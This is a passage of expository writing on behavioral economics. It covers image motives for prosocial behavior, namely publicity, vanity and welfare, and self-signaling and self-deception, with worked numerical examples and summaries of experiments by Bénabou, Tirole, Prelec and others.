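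The survey partly supports the extended model. As the model predicts, people in countries that gave donors time off were more likely to have donated if the local norm approved of it. For money, the survey found no reliable evidence that the effect of the reward depended on the norm, although people donated more in countries with favorable norms whether or not donors were paid. People in countries that paid donors were less likely to have given blood, but that may be because countries short of blood are more likely to offer money. The survey also asked whether people had ever donated, and some probably did so before the current rewards existed.

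### Why people give exactly half

Visibility can change how many people do a good deed, and it can also lead them to choose the same conventional version of it. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Many dictators pass on exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, point out that a taste for fairness does not fully explain this, because few dictators give slightly less than half, and the number who give exactly half depends on whether others can see them. They propose that people like others to see them as fair.

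To see how this produces a gap just below half, suppose people's concern for fairness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone agrees that half is fair. The wish to look fair pushes gifts up, but only as far as half, because giving away more would also be unequal. The fairest people therefore all give half, and observers cannot tell them apart. If everyone above 0.6 gives half, observers assume that a person who gives half is at the group's average, 0.8. Someone at 0.6 who gave slightly less than half would look like a 0.6, losing 0.2 of image to save a few cents. She therefore gives either half or noticeably less.

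Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory by giving dictators a possible excuse. According to *Reputation*, a chapter on Jason Collins's behavioral economics site, each dictator had $20 to divide. A computer also chose a division, giving everything to either the dictator or the receiver with equal probability. The computer's division replaced the dictator's with probability p, which both players knew. Only the dictator saw the computer's choice.

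Suppose 30 percent of dictators would keep everything. If p, the chance that the computer decides, is 0, a receiver who gets nothing knows that the dictator is responsible. If p is 0.75, the computer leaves the receiver with nothing in 37.5 percent of games and the dictator does so in 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5 percent, so the chance that the dictator is responsible when the receiver gets nothing is only one in six. An equal split can come only from the dictator, whatever the value of p.

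A dictator who cares only about the division of the money has no reason to change her choice when p rises, because her choice matters only when the computer doesn't intervene. For a dictator who cares about looking fair, a higher p reduces the harm to her image from keeping everything. As the theory predicts, more dictators kept everything and fewer split the money equally as p rose. Fear of disappointing the receiver probably doesn't explain this change. The computer gives the receiver 10 dollars on average, at least as much as most dictators do, so a higher p would not make the receiver expect less.

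These results suggest that publicity can raise small gifts to a conventional amount without raising them much further. The law-school donors who gave exactly the minimum for a published category were probably responding similarly. A charity that wants larger gifts may gain more by changing the suggested amount than by publicizing names more widely. Bunching at the conventional amount also makes each gift there less informative about the donor, who could be anywhere from fairly to extremely generous.

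### When some people are vainer than others

When some people care more about their image than others, publicity makes a good deed a weaker signal of generosity, as payment does. The more attention a deed attracts, the more likely it is that the person did it for the attention.

Bénabou and Tirole include such differences in their model. In the simplest version, there is no pay, a deed of size a has a cost of a²/2, and altruism v and vanity w vary independently, with vanity averaging 1. Visibility is x, and r is how much one more unit of the deed raises observers' estimate of the person's altruism.

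1. An extra unit brings a person her altruism v plus its image value, x·r·w. She continues until this equals the marginal cost, so a = v + x·r·w.
2. Observers see a but not v or w. The variation in deeds is Var(v) + x²·r²·Var(w), and only the first term comes from altruism.
3. With normal distributions, observers attribute to altruism its share of the variation:

   r = Var(v) / (Var(v) + x²·r²·Var(w))

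4. Let s be the variance of vanity divided by the variance of altruism. Dividing through by Var(v) gives

   r = 1 / (1 + s·x²·r²)

The quantity r appears on both sides because vain people respond to it. If a deed reveals a lot about altruism, it is worth more to them, so they do more of it, and then it reveals less. The solution is the value at which these effects balance. With s = 1, the results are:

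| Visibility x | What a deed reveals, r | Image incentive, x·r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 68 | 0.06 | 4 |

The average person's effort is her altruism plus the image incentive in the last column. Raising visibility from 2 to 10 doubles the incentive, from 1 to 2. If everyone were equally vain, r would stay at 1 and the incentive would rise from 2 to 10. At high visibility, the incentive grows only with the cube root of x, so doubling the incentive takes about eight times as much publicity. Publicity never reduces total effort in this version of the model, but a sponsor who pays for publicity should stop adding more at some point.

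Publicity also changes why some people do more good than others. Differences in altruism account for half of the variation in deeds at a visibility of 2 but only a fifth at 10, and differences in vanity account for the rest. An employer who uses volunteer work to identify altruists would therefore do better in a town where few people hear about such work.

People seem to differ in how much they want an audience. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalyzed experiments in which participants could pay to have their scores in a charity task shown to others. Some people would pay more the higher their score, some would pay the same regardless of score, and others showed no consistent pattern. These answers make it unlikely that s is zero, but they don't measure s, because they depend on both vanity and people's guesses about what observers would conclude.

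Ali and Bénabou (2020) examine how this loss of information affects a government's decisions. An official deciding how much to spend on a cause might look at private contributions to find out how much people value it. In the example above, average effort is average altruism plus x·r times average vanity. Suppose residents know the average vanity in their town, but the official's guess is off by 0.5. The official's estimate of average altruism is then off by 0.5 at a visibility of 2 and by 1 at a visibility of 10. If residents can't see each other's contributions, vanity has no effect, so average effort equals average altruism and the official's estimate is exact.

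So there is a case for privacy even if publicity would increase contributions. The official does not need to know who gave what, and a charity can report its total without publishing names. The best level of privacy depends on how uncertain the official is. If everyone already agrees on the value of vaccination, an official learns little from seeing who would get vaccinated unobserved, so little information is lost by making it public. If opinions about a cause are changing quickly, private contributions are more informative than public ones.

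### Looking good and doing good

Image motives depend on what an audience believes is good, so if the audience is wrong about which deeds matter, publicity will encourage the wrong ones. Karing's experiment gives some evidence of this. The fourth vaccination in Sierra Leone is the third dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two doses give most children basic protection, but Karing cites World Health Organization guidance that a third is needed for 94 to 100 percent of children to reach protective levels against diphtheria. Parents saw little benefit in the third dose, and a green bracelet for getting it on time barely changed what they did. The test is indirect, because neighbors' trouble interpreting yellow bracelets might also explain the result.

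People may also prefer a harder way of helping to an easier one because the difficulty impresses observers. Suppose two charities do equally useful work, and one asks supporters to climb a mountain before donating. The climb helps nobody, but only someone who cares a great deal would put up with it, so it is a better signal of concern. Bénabou and Tirole show that competition between charities can lead them to ask for such sacrifices, which leave people worse off without producing more of the public good. They call this "holier-than-thou competition".

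An audience may also discourage deeds it dislikes. The Princeton laboratory experiment tested this by having some students work for the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group that 72 percent of students on campus viewed negatively. When students worked without pay for a cause they thought their peers disliked, they pressed only 200 to 300 pairs of keys, and an audience made no significant difference, possibly because effort was already too low to fall much further.

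Pay revealed a larger difference. In private, it raised effort for a disliked cause from 204 pairs to 559, but in public it had no significant effect. Students were willing to earn money for themselves and the disliked cause when nobody would find out, but apparently not when they had to announce it. Supporters and opponents of the National Rifle Association disagree about whether working for it is a good deed, but an audience of opponents would discourage the work whether or not it is one.

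This result does not follow from a simple image model. If students wanted to avoid looking like supporters of gun rights, pay should have raised effort more in public than in private, because a student working for money looks less like a supporter. The opposite happened, which suggests that students also minded looking greedy, or thought that helping a bad cause for money was worse than helping it out of conviction.

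People's beliefs about their audience also matter. The Saudi men who underestimated other men's support for wives working outside the home might have hidden their own support to protect their reputations. In such a case, visibility discourages a deed that most observers would approve of. Publishing the results of an anonymous survey might then do more good than making individual behavior more visible.

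### Who gains from publicity

If observers reason correctly, publicity cannot raise average esteem. In the evenly spread riverbank town, 40 percent of residents volunteer and have an image of 0.8, while the other 60 percent have an image of 0.3:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

Observers' estimates of people's altruism, averaged over everyone, equal the average altruism they assumed before seeing anyone act. This holds for any level of visibility and any number of volunteers, because correct estimates must average out to the true average. In symbols, E[E(v | a)] = E(v), where v is a person's altruism and a is the action observers see.

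When image enters utility linearly, as it does here, publicity can therefore raise total welfare only through the deeds it produces. In the riverbank town, publicity gets the 20 percent of residents whose altruism is between 0.6 and 0.8 to volunteer. Volunteering costs each of them 0.8, so apart from image they lose 0.1 on average, or 0.02 per resident of the town. If each volunteer's morning is worth 0.5 to the rest of the town, the extra work is worth 0.1 per resident, and publicity makes the town better off by 0.08 per resident. If a morning were worth less than 0.1, publicity would make the town worse off.

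Individual results differ widely from these averages. At a visibility of 0.4, an absentee loses 0.08 in image, and someone who would have come anyway gains 0.12. Before counting the cleaner riverbank, everyone with altruism below 0.68 is worse off, including some of the volunteers. The cleaner riverbank more than offsets these losses if a morning's work is worth 0.5 and everyone benefits equally. If it is worth only 0.3, each resident gains 0.06 from the extra work, and the absentees are worse off overall.

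In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) measured such gains and losses directly in experiments on exercise and charity. In the charity experiments, participants did a task to earn points that became donations. Before starting, each participant stated how much she would pay to have her score shown to others, or to keep it hidden, for each of 18 possible ranges of scores. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their answers helped determine whether others would see their scores.

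Fries reproduced the results and corrected two small coding errors, which did not change the conclusions. His corrected estimates show that the chance of recognition raised scores in all three groups. The table's last two columns follow from his curves showing how much people would pay at each score.

| Participants | Average score in private | Increase with recognition | Value of recognition at a score of zero | Score at which recognition is worth nothing |
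|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online (Prolific) | 808 | 104 | −$0.73 | about 540 |
| Berkeley laboratory | 990 | 135 | −$3.33 | about 980 |
| Boston University class | 816 | 116 | −$5.08 | about 1,480 |

People would pay to be seen if their scores were high and to stay hidden if their scores were low. If they cared only about how a rational audience would revise its opinion of them, recognition would be worth nothing to someone with an average score. But a student in the Boston class with the average score of about 930 would have paid about $2 to avoid being seen, and an online participant with an average score would have paid about 40 cents to be seen. The study found that public recognition raised welfare in some groups, lowered it in others and made no measurable difference in the rest.

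This doesn't contradict the result about average esteem, which concerns what observers believe. People can be wrong about what observers will conclude, or care about something else. Students in the Boston class may have overestimated how well their classmates would do, or disliked being singled out in front of people they would see again. Strangers on the internet had less reason to worry. Researchers could check whether participants misjudged the audience by asking the audience what it thought of people with each score and comparing the answers with what participants expected.

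Welfare also depends on whether people feel shame more strongly than pride. Among the online participants, each additional 100 points added less to the value of recognition as scores rose, which is what one would expect if shame is the stronger feeling. In the two student groups, the relationship between scores and the value of recognition was not distinguishable from a straight line. The Boston class was one of these groups and had the largest average loss, so its loss seems to have come mainly from the high score students felt they had to reach.

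The results of such experiments may not hold if everyone's behavior becomes public. Fries notes that people often judge an act against what others usually do. If recognition makes everyone work harder, the usual level rises, and a score that once impressed people becomes ordinary. A small trial can miss this effect because most people's behavior hasn't changed. Butera and his co-authors therefore used their measurements to estimate a model of the whole population instead of just scaling up the results.

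Even the stated payments may not measure welfare exactly. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that choices are a poor guide to well-being when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. A participant who would enjoy having her high score shown might feel boastful about paying for it and offer less than it is worth to her. Someone with a low score might be too ashamed to pay to hide it. In both cases, the payments would understate how much people care about whether others see their scores.

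## Signaling to oneself

The 2006 utility function counts a person among her own observers, which is harder to explain than an outside audience. A neighbor who sees a woman cleaning the riverbank can only guess why she came, but the woman presumably knows. If she came in order to feel generous, coming should not convince her that she is, and so she had no reason to come. Economists have two main answers. One is that people lack direct access to some of their own traits, and the other is that they know their motives when they act but later forget them.

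### The inner spectator

Adam Smith, in *Of the Character of Virtue*, called his impartial spectator "the great inmate of the breast" and held that nobody behaves well for a whole lifetime without regard for its opinion. This spectator represents more than other people's likely opinions. In a passage quoted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Adam Smith and Loveliness*, Smith wrote that a person "desires, not only praise, but praiseworthiness", or deserving praise even if nobody gives it.

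Suppose a man has kept money he found, everyone still thinks he is honest, and a pill would make him forget what he did. If he wants only praise, he doesn't need the pill. If he wants to believe that he deserves praise, he should take it. If he wants to deserve praise, as Smith's man does, the pill is useless because he would still have kept the money. Economic models of self-image leave out this last desire. Their utility functions include what the man believes about himself but not what is true of him, so the man they describe would take the pill.

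*Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes the psychologist Daryl Bem's 1972 self-perception theory, which holds that people interpret their own actions much as an outside observer would. Prelec and Bodner trace the idea back to William James, who thought that people feel afraid partly because they notice themselves running. On Bem's view, a woman who keeps turning up at the riverbank concludes that she cares about the river, just as her neighbor does from watching her. The theory explains this inference, but it doesn't imply that anyone would choose an act for the sake of what she could infer from it.

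An experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) suggests that people do signal to themselves. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could stand. They then heard a lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and affects how exercise changes a person's tolerance for cold. Half were told that a bad heart raises tolerance, and half that it lowers it. After a minute of exercise they repeated the cold-water test, and most shifted in whichever direction meant a healthy heart, although this could not improve their hearts. Most were unaware of trying to influence the result. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, point out that a significant minority admitted to trying, and that these people were pessimistic about their hearts. People who notice their own motive therefore seem not to be reassured by the signal, but most participants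 didn't notice theirs.

### Outcome utility and diagnostic utility

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec turned this behavior into a model in the 1990s. In the notation used so far, a person chooses an act a to maximize

U = u(a, v) + λ·E[W(v) | a]

- v is her type, such as her altruism.
- u(a, v) is outcome utility, the value of the act and its consequences to a person of type v, apart from anything she learns from it.
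- W(v) is how good it would feel to discover for certain that she is type v.
- E[W(v) | a] is the average of W(v) over the types she still thinks possible once she has seen herself do a. Diagnostic utility is the change in this average caused by seeing the act.
- λ is the weight she puts on such news.

If W(v) = v, the last term has the same form as the image term in the 2006 model, with λ in place of visibility.

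For self-signaling to work, a person's type must influence her choice even though she cannot observe it directly. Prelec and Bodner say that the "gut" knows the type and the conscious mind does not. Someone offered a drink at breakfast may be unable to predict by introspection whether she will accept, yet her inclination to drink affects whether she does. Because the choice depends on her type, she can learn about her type from it, whereas she would learn nothing about it from an act she was forced to do.

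How much people learn about themselves from an act need not be in proportion to the stakes. Taking one dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking shows that a person is a thief just as surely as taking the whole plate. This helps explain why people agonize over trivial lapses, and why a dieter refuses a single cookie that could not affect her weight.

### Two readings of the same act

She must still infer her type from the act, and Prelec and Bodner consider two rules for doing so. In the face-value reading, she assumes that she chose for the outcome alone and gives herself full credit. In the true reading, she knows that she also wanted good news about herself, so she gives herself less credit, as she would a colleague who made a gift to impress the boss.

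These readings can lead to different choices. Suppose a woman lives in the town with few very altruistic people, where average altruism is 1/3. A morning at the riverbank costs 0.9, λ is also 0.9, and nobody else will know whether she went. At the start, she believes only that her altruism could be that of any resident. Her actual altruism is 0.4, so going would cost her 0.5 more than it is worth to her, leaving aside any news about herself.

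If she ignores the self-signaling motive when she interprets her acts, she thinks only people with altruism above 0.9 would go. If she accounts for it, she knows that some less altruistic people also go because they want good news about themselves. The cutoff t then solves t + 0.9·D(t) = 0.9, where D(t) = 2/(3(2 − t)) is the gap in average altruism between people who go and people who don't. The solution is t = 0.5.

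| | Face-value reading | True reading |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of her altruism if she goes | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Her estimate if she stays home | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Value of the difference to her (× 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Net cost of going, apart from the news | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| What she does | Goes | Stays home |

If nobody in this town cared about self-image, 1 percent of residents would go. If everyone used the true reading, 25 percent would go, and if everyone used the face-value reading, 42 percent would. The face-value readers have an average self-image of 0.58, although the town's average altruism is 0.33. The true readers' self-images average exactly 0.33, for the same reason that publicity cannot raise average esteem among rational observers.

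But discounting doesn't always discourage good deeds. In the evenly spread town, the gap is 1/2 at every cutoff, so the two readings produce the same choices and differ only in how people feel afterwards. In the town with few very selfish people, the true readers do more, because they know that self-image brings most people out and that staying home would therefore place them among the more selfish.

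Prelec and Bodner suspect that the face-value reading is close to how people think, because there is much evidence that people rate themselves too highly. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, which reports an experiment on cheating, gives them some support. Participants who had the answers to one test scored well on it and then overestimated their scores on the next two, even though they could check that those tests came without answers. Their predictions were no longer significantly too high on the fourth test. They seem to have taken the first score at face value until they had seen repeated evidence against it.

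In the true reading, people can become increasingly strict with themselves. Once moderately good behavior is common among people who want good news about themselves, it no longer sets anyone apart, and the better types must do more to feel sure that they are good. Prelec and Bodner expect this to end in rules with no exceptions. They compare it to compulsive handwashing, where failing to wash proves that the hands are dirty even though washing doesn't prove that they are clean.

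Their main example shows that giving in to temptation can hurt a person's self-image far more than resisting helps it. Tom is tempted to have a casual affair. The strength of the temptation is the sum of his lasting inclination to such affairs and the chemistry of the moment. Each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he can't tell them apart. Before deciding, his best estimate of his inclination is 0.5. Suppose he gives in only when the sum exceeds 1.8, which happens 2 percent of the time. Resisting then lowers his estimate only to 0.49, but giving in raises it to 0.93.

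Harry faces the same temptation but cares only about how often he will give in later. If he uses the same cutoff and lapses, he also concludes that his inclination is strong. Yet he expects to lapse on only about 13 percent of similar occasions, because even a strongly inclined man needs unusual chemistry to reach 1.8. A lapse may therefore upset a person who cares about his inclination much more than one who cares about his future behavior.

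### Forgotten motives, identity and taboos

Bénabou and Tirole explain self-signaling by assuming that people's memory of their motives fades. In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), the actor and the observer are the same person at different times. When she acts, she still has some access to her real values, and she acts partly to influence what she will later believe.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone can know her motive when she acts and still find the act worthwhile, because she may later forget the motive. If she remembers it with probability m, the act can affect her later self-image only when she forgets, which happens with probability 1 − m. Someone who always remembered her motives, or who kept an honest diary of them and reread it, would have no use for self-signaling. In Prelec and Bodner's model the diary would make no difference, because the part of her that writes it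 never had access to her type. The act also improves her self-image immediately in their model, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's it does so after she has forgotten her motive. These differences could be tested, although people may well signal to themselves in both ways.

Bénabou and Tirole call acts of this kind investments in identity. Suppose a man belongs to a religious order and is equally likely to be devout or lukewarm. A pilgrimage has a net cost of 10 to a devout man and 30 to a lukewarm one. He has an even chance of later remembering how he felt, and otherwise he will remember only whether he went. Let S be how much more he would later value being certain that he is devout than being certain that he is lukewarm.

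- With S = 40, going is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 in later self-image if only the devout go. This is enough for a devout man and too little for a lukewarm one, so the pilgrimage separates them.
- With S = 140, everyone goes. A man who remembers only that he went still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is devout, but one who remembers staying home would be sure he was lukewarm. Going is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 140 = 35, which covers even the lukewarm man's cost.

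S is likely to be larger for a man who has given thirty years of his life to the order. In the second case, the average cost per man rises from 5 to 20, and nobody can tell any longer from the pilgrimage whether he is devout. Bénabou and Tirole call this a treadmill effect: people who have already invested a lot in an identity keep investing more without becoming any surer of it.

They also find that people invest most in an identity when they are moderately confident in it. A person invests less in her faith, for example, if she is already sure of it or has nearly given it up, because she then has little to prove or protect. A mild challenge to an identity can therefore make people reaffirm it, while a severe one makes them abandon it.

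By the same logic, even finding something out can hurt a person's self-image. Suppose 80 percent of people would never sell the land where their parents are buried, and the other 20 percent would sell at a high enough price. A developer leaves a sealed offer. It has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a price that would leave a willing seller 400 better off, so opening it is worth 20 on average to her and nothing to someone who would never sell.

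If she leaves the envelope sealed, she can keep believing with probability 0.8 that the land is priceless to her. If she opens it, she will remember having been curious, and only a willing seller would be curious. Suppose being certain that she would never sell is worth 50 more to her than being certain that she would. Opening the envelope then lowers the value of her self-image by 0.8 × 50 = 40, which is more than she gains by opening it, so nobody opens it.

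This is roughly how Bénabou and Tirole explain taboos on mere thoughts. Considering the price does the harm, before anyone has sold anything. The example also shows why a taboo is weak evidence of how people feel. People leave the envelope sealed whether they would refuse any price or would have taken the money, and the willing sellers give up an average of 20 each to avoid finding out which they are. A taboo should break down if the possible gain is large enough, or if someone reads the price aloud without being asked, because hearing it would then be no evidence about the listener.

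*Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) extends this reasoning to whole societies. A country may not know how much it values due process until it has to choose between due process and convenience. Prelec argues that citizens should stop deliberating and follow the rule if they care much more about what such a choice would reveal than about its direct consequences.

### Can good news be a reason to act?

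Signaling to oneself may be irrational, even if people do it. Prelec takes the hardest case from the sociologist Max Weber. Calvinists believed that God had chosen whom to save before they were born and that nothing they did could change this, yet they were famous for strict conduct. Weber argued that good works were useless for gaining salvation but indispensable as a sign of it, and so a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation".

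Prelec also uses a modern case from John Monterosso and George Ainslie, in which a smoker who is trying to quit wants a single cigarette. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, she would have no reason to refuse the cigarette. She would also have no reason to refuse if the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today, since one cigarette is nearly harmless. Refusing seems worthwhile only while she doesn't know whether she will keep smoking, even though it doesn't settle what happens tomorrow.

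The objection can be put as a short argument:

1. What a person does now cannot change the trait that it reveals.
2. The wish for something good gives her a reason to act only if the act makes that good thing more likely.
3. Therefore, the wish to have the trait gives her no reason to do what people with the trait do.

Bovens, in *A Response to Prelec*, accepts this argument wherever its first premise is true. He explains it with the difference between observing an event and bringing it about. In California, seeing a lawn sprinkler running is a sign of summer, and so of little rain, but turning one on does not stop the rain. He gives the Calvinist's choice the same structure. These are the expected utilities when the sin is pleasant and God has already decided:

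| | Commits the sin | Refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Among the chosen | 1 | 5/6 |
| Not among the chosen | 1/6 | 0 |

Suppose sinners are almost never among the chosen and people who refrain almost always are. A man who observes himself sinning then expects a payoff of about 1/6, and one who observes himself refraining expects about 5/6, so observing the sin rather than restraint lowers his expected payoff by 2/3. But whether or not he is chosen, sinning leaves him 1/6 better off. A self-signaler adds the two effects, gets 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2 for sinning, and refrains. Bovens thinks this may describe real people accurately, but that the only rational choice in this simple case is to sin.

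Bovens notes that Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone. You may take it alone or together with a second box that contains a smaller sum. People who take one box usually find the money there, so taking one box is good news. But the money is already in place or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you more. Causal decision theorists, including Bovens, take both, while evidential decision theorists take one because they judge an act by how good the world probably is given that they do it.

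A self-signaler differs from an evidential decision theorist, though the two are often confused. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that the person's actual hidden type appears in their formula but not in the evidential one. Prelec's numbers for the smoker show the difference. Good news about her future is worth 2 to her. Satisfying her craving is worth 1 if deep down she expects never to smoke again, and 3 if she expects to smoke forever. She therefore smokes only if she expects to go on smoking, and she correctly learns from her choice what she expected. An evidential decision theorist would give both types of smoker the same advice, since they have the same conscious beliefs.

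Bovens sees two ways in which refusing the cigarette or the sin could be rational after all. One is that the first premise may be false. A person's character may not be fixed, and smoking one cigarette may weaken her resolve and make tomorrow's cigarette more likely. The other is that she can't help drawing conclusions from her acts, and those conclusions affect her peace of mind, which a rational person can take into account like any other consequence.

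The second way out seems enough for the economic models, because diagnostic utility is a feeling and the act causes that feeling. The objection still applies to someone who wants the trait itself. A Calvinist who wants to be saved, and doesn't care about feeling saved, gains nothing by refraining. The same is true of Smith's wish for praiseworthiness if that means wishing to have been a good person all along. But if deserving praise depends on what a person does, as it does for the man who kept the money, behaving well is part of what makes that person praiseworthy, and the first premise fails again.

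### When the signal is a statement

People can also signal to themselves by what they say. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a gathering at which a doctoral student who had made little progress in six years announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, but her reaction suggests that she was not confident of it.

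To describe such cases, they distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief guides what a person does and says but is hidden from her. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is what she feels after saying it. She attempts self-deception when her stated belief differs from her deep belief, and she succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief matches what she said. In the face-value reading, she always succeeds. In the true reading, the student may not be convinced by her announcement that she will finish, but saying "I won't finish" would convince her entirely, so she makes the optimistic statement to avoid saying that.

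They tested the model on 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean. Each student classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and earned 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group. The characters then appeared again in a new order. Students guessed each character's gender before seeing it and then classified it, earning 2 cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. Nobody received feedback until the end. The students were divided into two groups, and the three best performers in each also won 40 dollars, in one group for accurate classifications and in the other for accurate guesses.

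A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a character she had earlier classified as female can either admit that the guess was wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing her classification can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group's opinion determines the right answer. It can only make her feel that she guessed well, and it costs her money if her first classification was right.

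Let k be the reward for a correct classification and g the reward for a correct guess. Suppose she is certain deep down that her guess was wrong, but she always confirms her guesses and takes this into account when interpreting her answers. Confirming then leaves her belief that the guess was right at 0.5, while admitting the error would lower it to 0. She loses k by confirming and gains 0.5λg, so she confirms whenever λ exceeds 2k/g. Self-deception should therefore increase with the reward for guessing and decrease with the reward for classifying.

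Students might change some classifications simply because they were inconsistent, so the researchers compared how often students changed a classification to fit the guess with how often they changed one that already fit it.

| 40-dollar prize for | Changed to fit the guess | Changed away from the guess | Students with significant self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 53% |
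| Accurate guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 73% |

The prize for guessing more than doubled the gap between the two kinds of change, from 6.6 to 14.8 percentage points, as the model predicts. The most self-deceptive students were the most accurate at first, with 66.2 percent correct, but fell to 62.8 percent. At 2 cents a character, the drop cost them about 7 cents each in piece-rate pay, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much people would give up for a flattering belief.

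The students' confidence ratings fit the idea of two readings. Moderate self-deceivers, who confirmed 63 percent of their guesses, became more confident after confirming one. Strong self-deceivers, who confirmed 76 percent, gained no confidence from doing so but tended to lose confidence when they admitted an error. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that a success rate of around 60 percent can escape notice, while 75 percent is too high to believe when guessing at random. The strong self-deceivers would then have recognized their self-deception and continued it.

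This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers inferred awareness from the rate of confirmation rather than measuring it, and the average confidence of the three groups did not differ significantly. Some students may also have misunderstood the rules and thought their own classifications decided whether their guesses counted as correct. Such students would have confirmed their guesses often, quickly and without added confidence, as the strong self-deceivers did, and a larger prize for guessing would have made them confirm more often.

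### The two audiences compared

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec remark that their equations could equally describe two people, one of whom is trying to deceive the other. The first is an actor, who chooses and wants a good grade, and the second is an interpreter, who sees only the choice and wants to grade it correctly. They suggest that a mind might have evolved to keep the interpreter ignorant of feelings and intentions because that evidence is too easy to corrupt. On this account, a person judges herself by her actions because they are more reliable evidence.

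Real people are not quite so ignorant of themselves, and the two audiences differ in several ways.

| | Other people | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Only those they see or hear about | Nearly all, including secret ones |
| Intentions | Guessed from the act and the circumstances | Partly felt at the time, but unreliable and soon forgotten |
| Excuses | Can believe a false one or miss a true one | Knows the facts, but decides how much they excuse |
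| Standard | What the audience admires | Her own, often learned from others |
| Forgetting | Forget the act, or never knew of it | Forgets the motive sooner than the act |
| Who can influence the verdict | The actor, by publicity or concealment, and rivals and gossips | Mostly the actor herself, and sometimes a candid friend |

If a person and those around her see the same facts, apply the same standard and reason correctly, the shared mathematics predicts the same behavior for self-image as for social image. Rare deeds are still admirable and common ones respectable, and one person's good deeds affect another's in the same way. Pay still weakens the signal, because a woman who is unsure how much she likes money can't tell whether she came to help the river or to earn the fee.

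Social image and self-image differ most obviously when something is kept secret. Hiding a deed reduces its visibility to zero but does not change λ. If a charity secretly pays its volunteers, their neighbors will still admire them, but the volunteers know about the money and may think less of their own work. Similarly, if an employer secretly forces his staff to attend, they gain a good reputation but learn nothing good about themselves.

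Repeated giving should weaken the self-image motive more than the social-image motive. Suppose again that generous people give with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. A woman who starts at even odds and remembers three gifts is 98.5 percent sure that she is generous, and a fourth gift raises this only to 99.6 percent. A stranger who sees just the fourth gift raises his estimate from 50 to 80 percent. Her self-image motive should therefore fade as her record grows, while the wish to impress a series of strangers could keep her giving for years. Prelec and Bodner avoid this conclusion by assuming that people forget earlier choices when they face the next one. They know of no evidence that people care less as they age about what their choices reveal about them, and they observe that people who have just given a bad lecture tend to forget their good ones.

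Self-image may create a stronger incentive than social image when people differ in vanity. In the earlier example, those differences held the image incentive down to 2 at a visibility of 10. A woman who knew exactly how much she wanted to think well of herself could discount that motive when inferring her altruism from her actions. With λ equal to 10, her incentive would then be the full 10. But she would have to know her own vanity better than her own altruism, and it isn't clear why she would.

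People also deceive themselves more easily when the evidence is vague. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told participants that speed at tracking dots was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence, then asked them to track dots as fast as they could. Participants deceived themselves when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise figures. Vague evidence can mislead an outside observer too, but the observer has less reason to want the flattering interpretation.

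The two audiences, oneself and others, are also linked. *Protesting too much*, a 2011 commentary on the evolution of self-deception, points out that someone who has convinced herself that she has an admirable trait can mislead others about it without guilt. They would then be treating her sincerity as evidence of the trait, although it came from self-deception.

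## Whether people act for self-image when no one else can see

Theories of self-signaling predict good behavior in complete privacy, but so do several simpler explanations. To isolate self-image, an experiment must meet two conditions. First, nobody except the participant, not even the experimenter, can ever learn what she did, and she must believe this. Otherwise she may be protecting her reputation. Second, the experimenter must change what she can infer about herself from the act without changing its costs, its consequences or the rules, since she may respond to those changes instead.

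The cold-water experiment came close to meeting the second condition. Quattrone and Tversky changed little except what tolerance for cold supposedly revealed about the heart. But they recorded how long each participant lasted, so some may have wanted to look healthy to the experimenters.

Secrecy is difficult because researchers need data on behavior they have promised not to see. They can get around this by measuring the behavior of a group instead of each person. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin alone in a booth and may take a dollar from a shared jar if it lands heads. If 70 dollars are missing afterward, about 20 of the 50 people who got tails probably took money, but nobody can tell which 20. The experiments that follow all fall short of this ideal in different ways.

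### Giving that may not count

One way to encourage self-signaling is to lower the expected cost of giving. In *Self-signaling and social-signaling in giving*, Grossman (2015) varied the probability that the dictator's choice in a dictator game would take effect. A dictator who chooses to give learns something about herself even if the choice doesn't take effect, but she loses the money only if it does.

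Let p be the probability that her choice takes effect, c the cost of the gift, v what the gift is worth to her apart from any image, and N the value of the good news about herself. She gives if

p·(v − c) + N > 0

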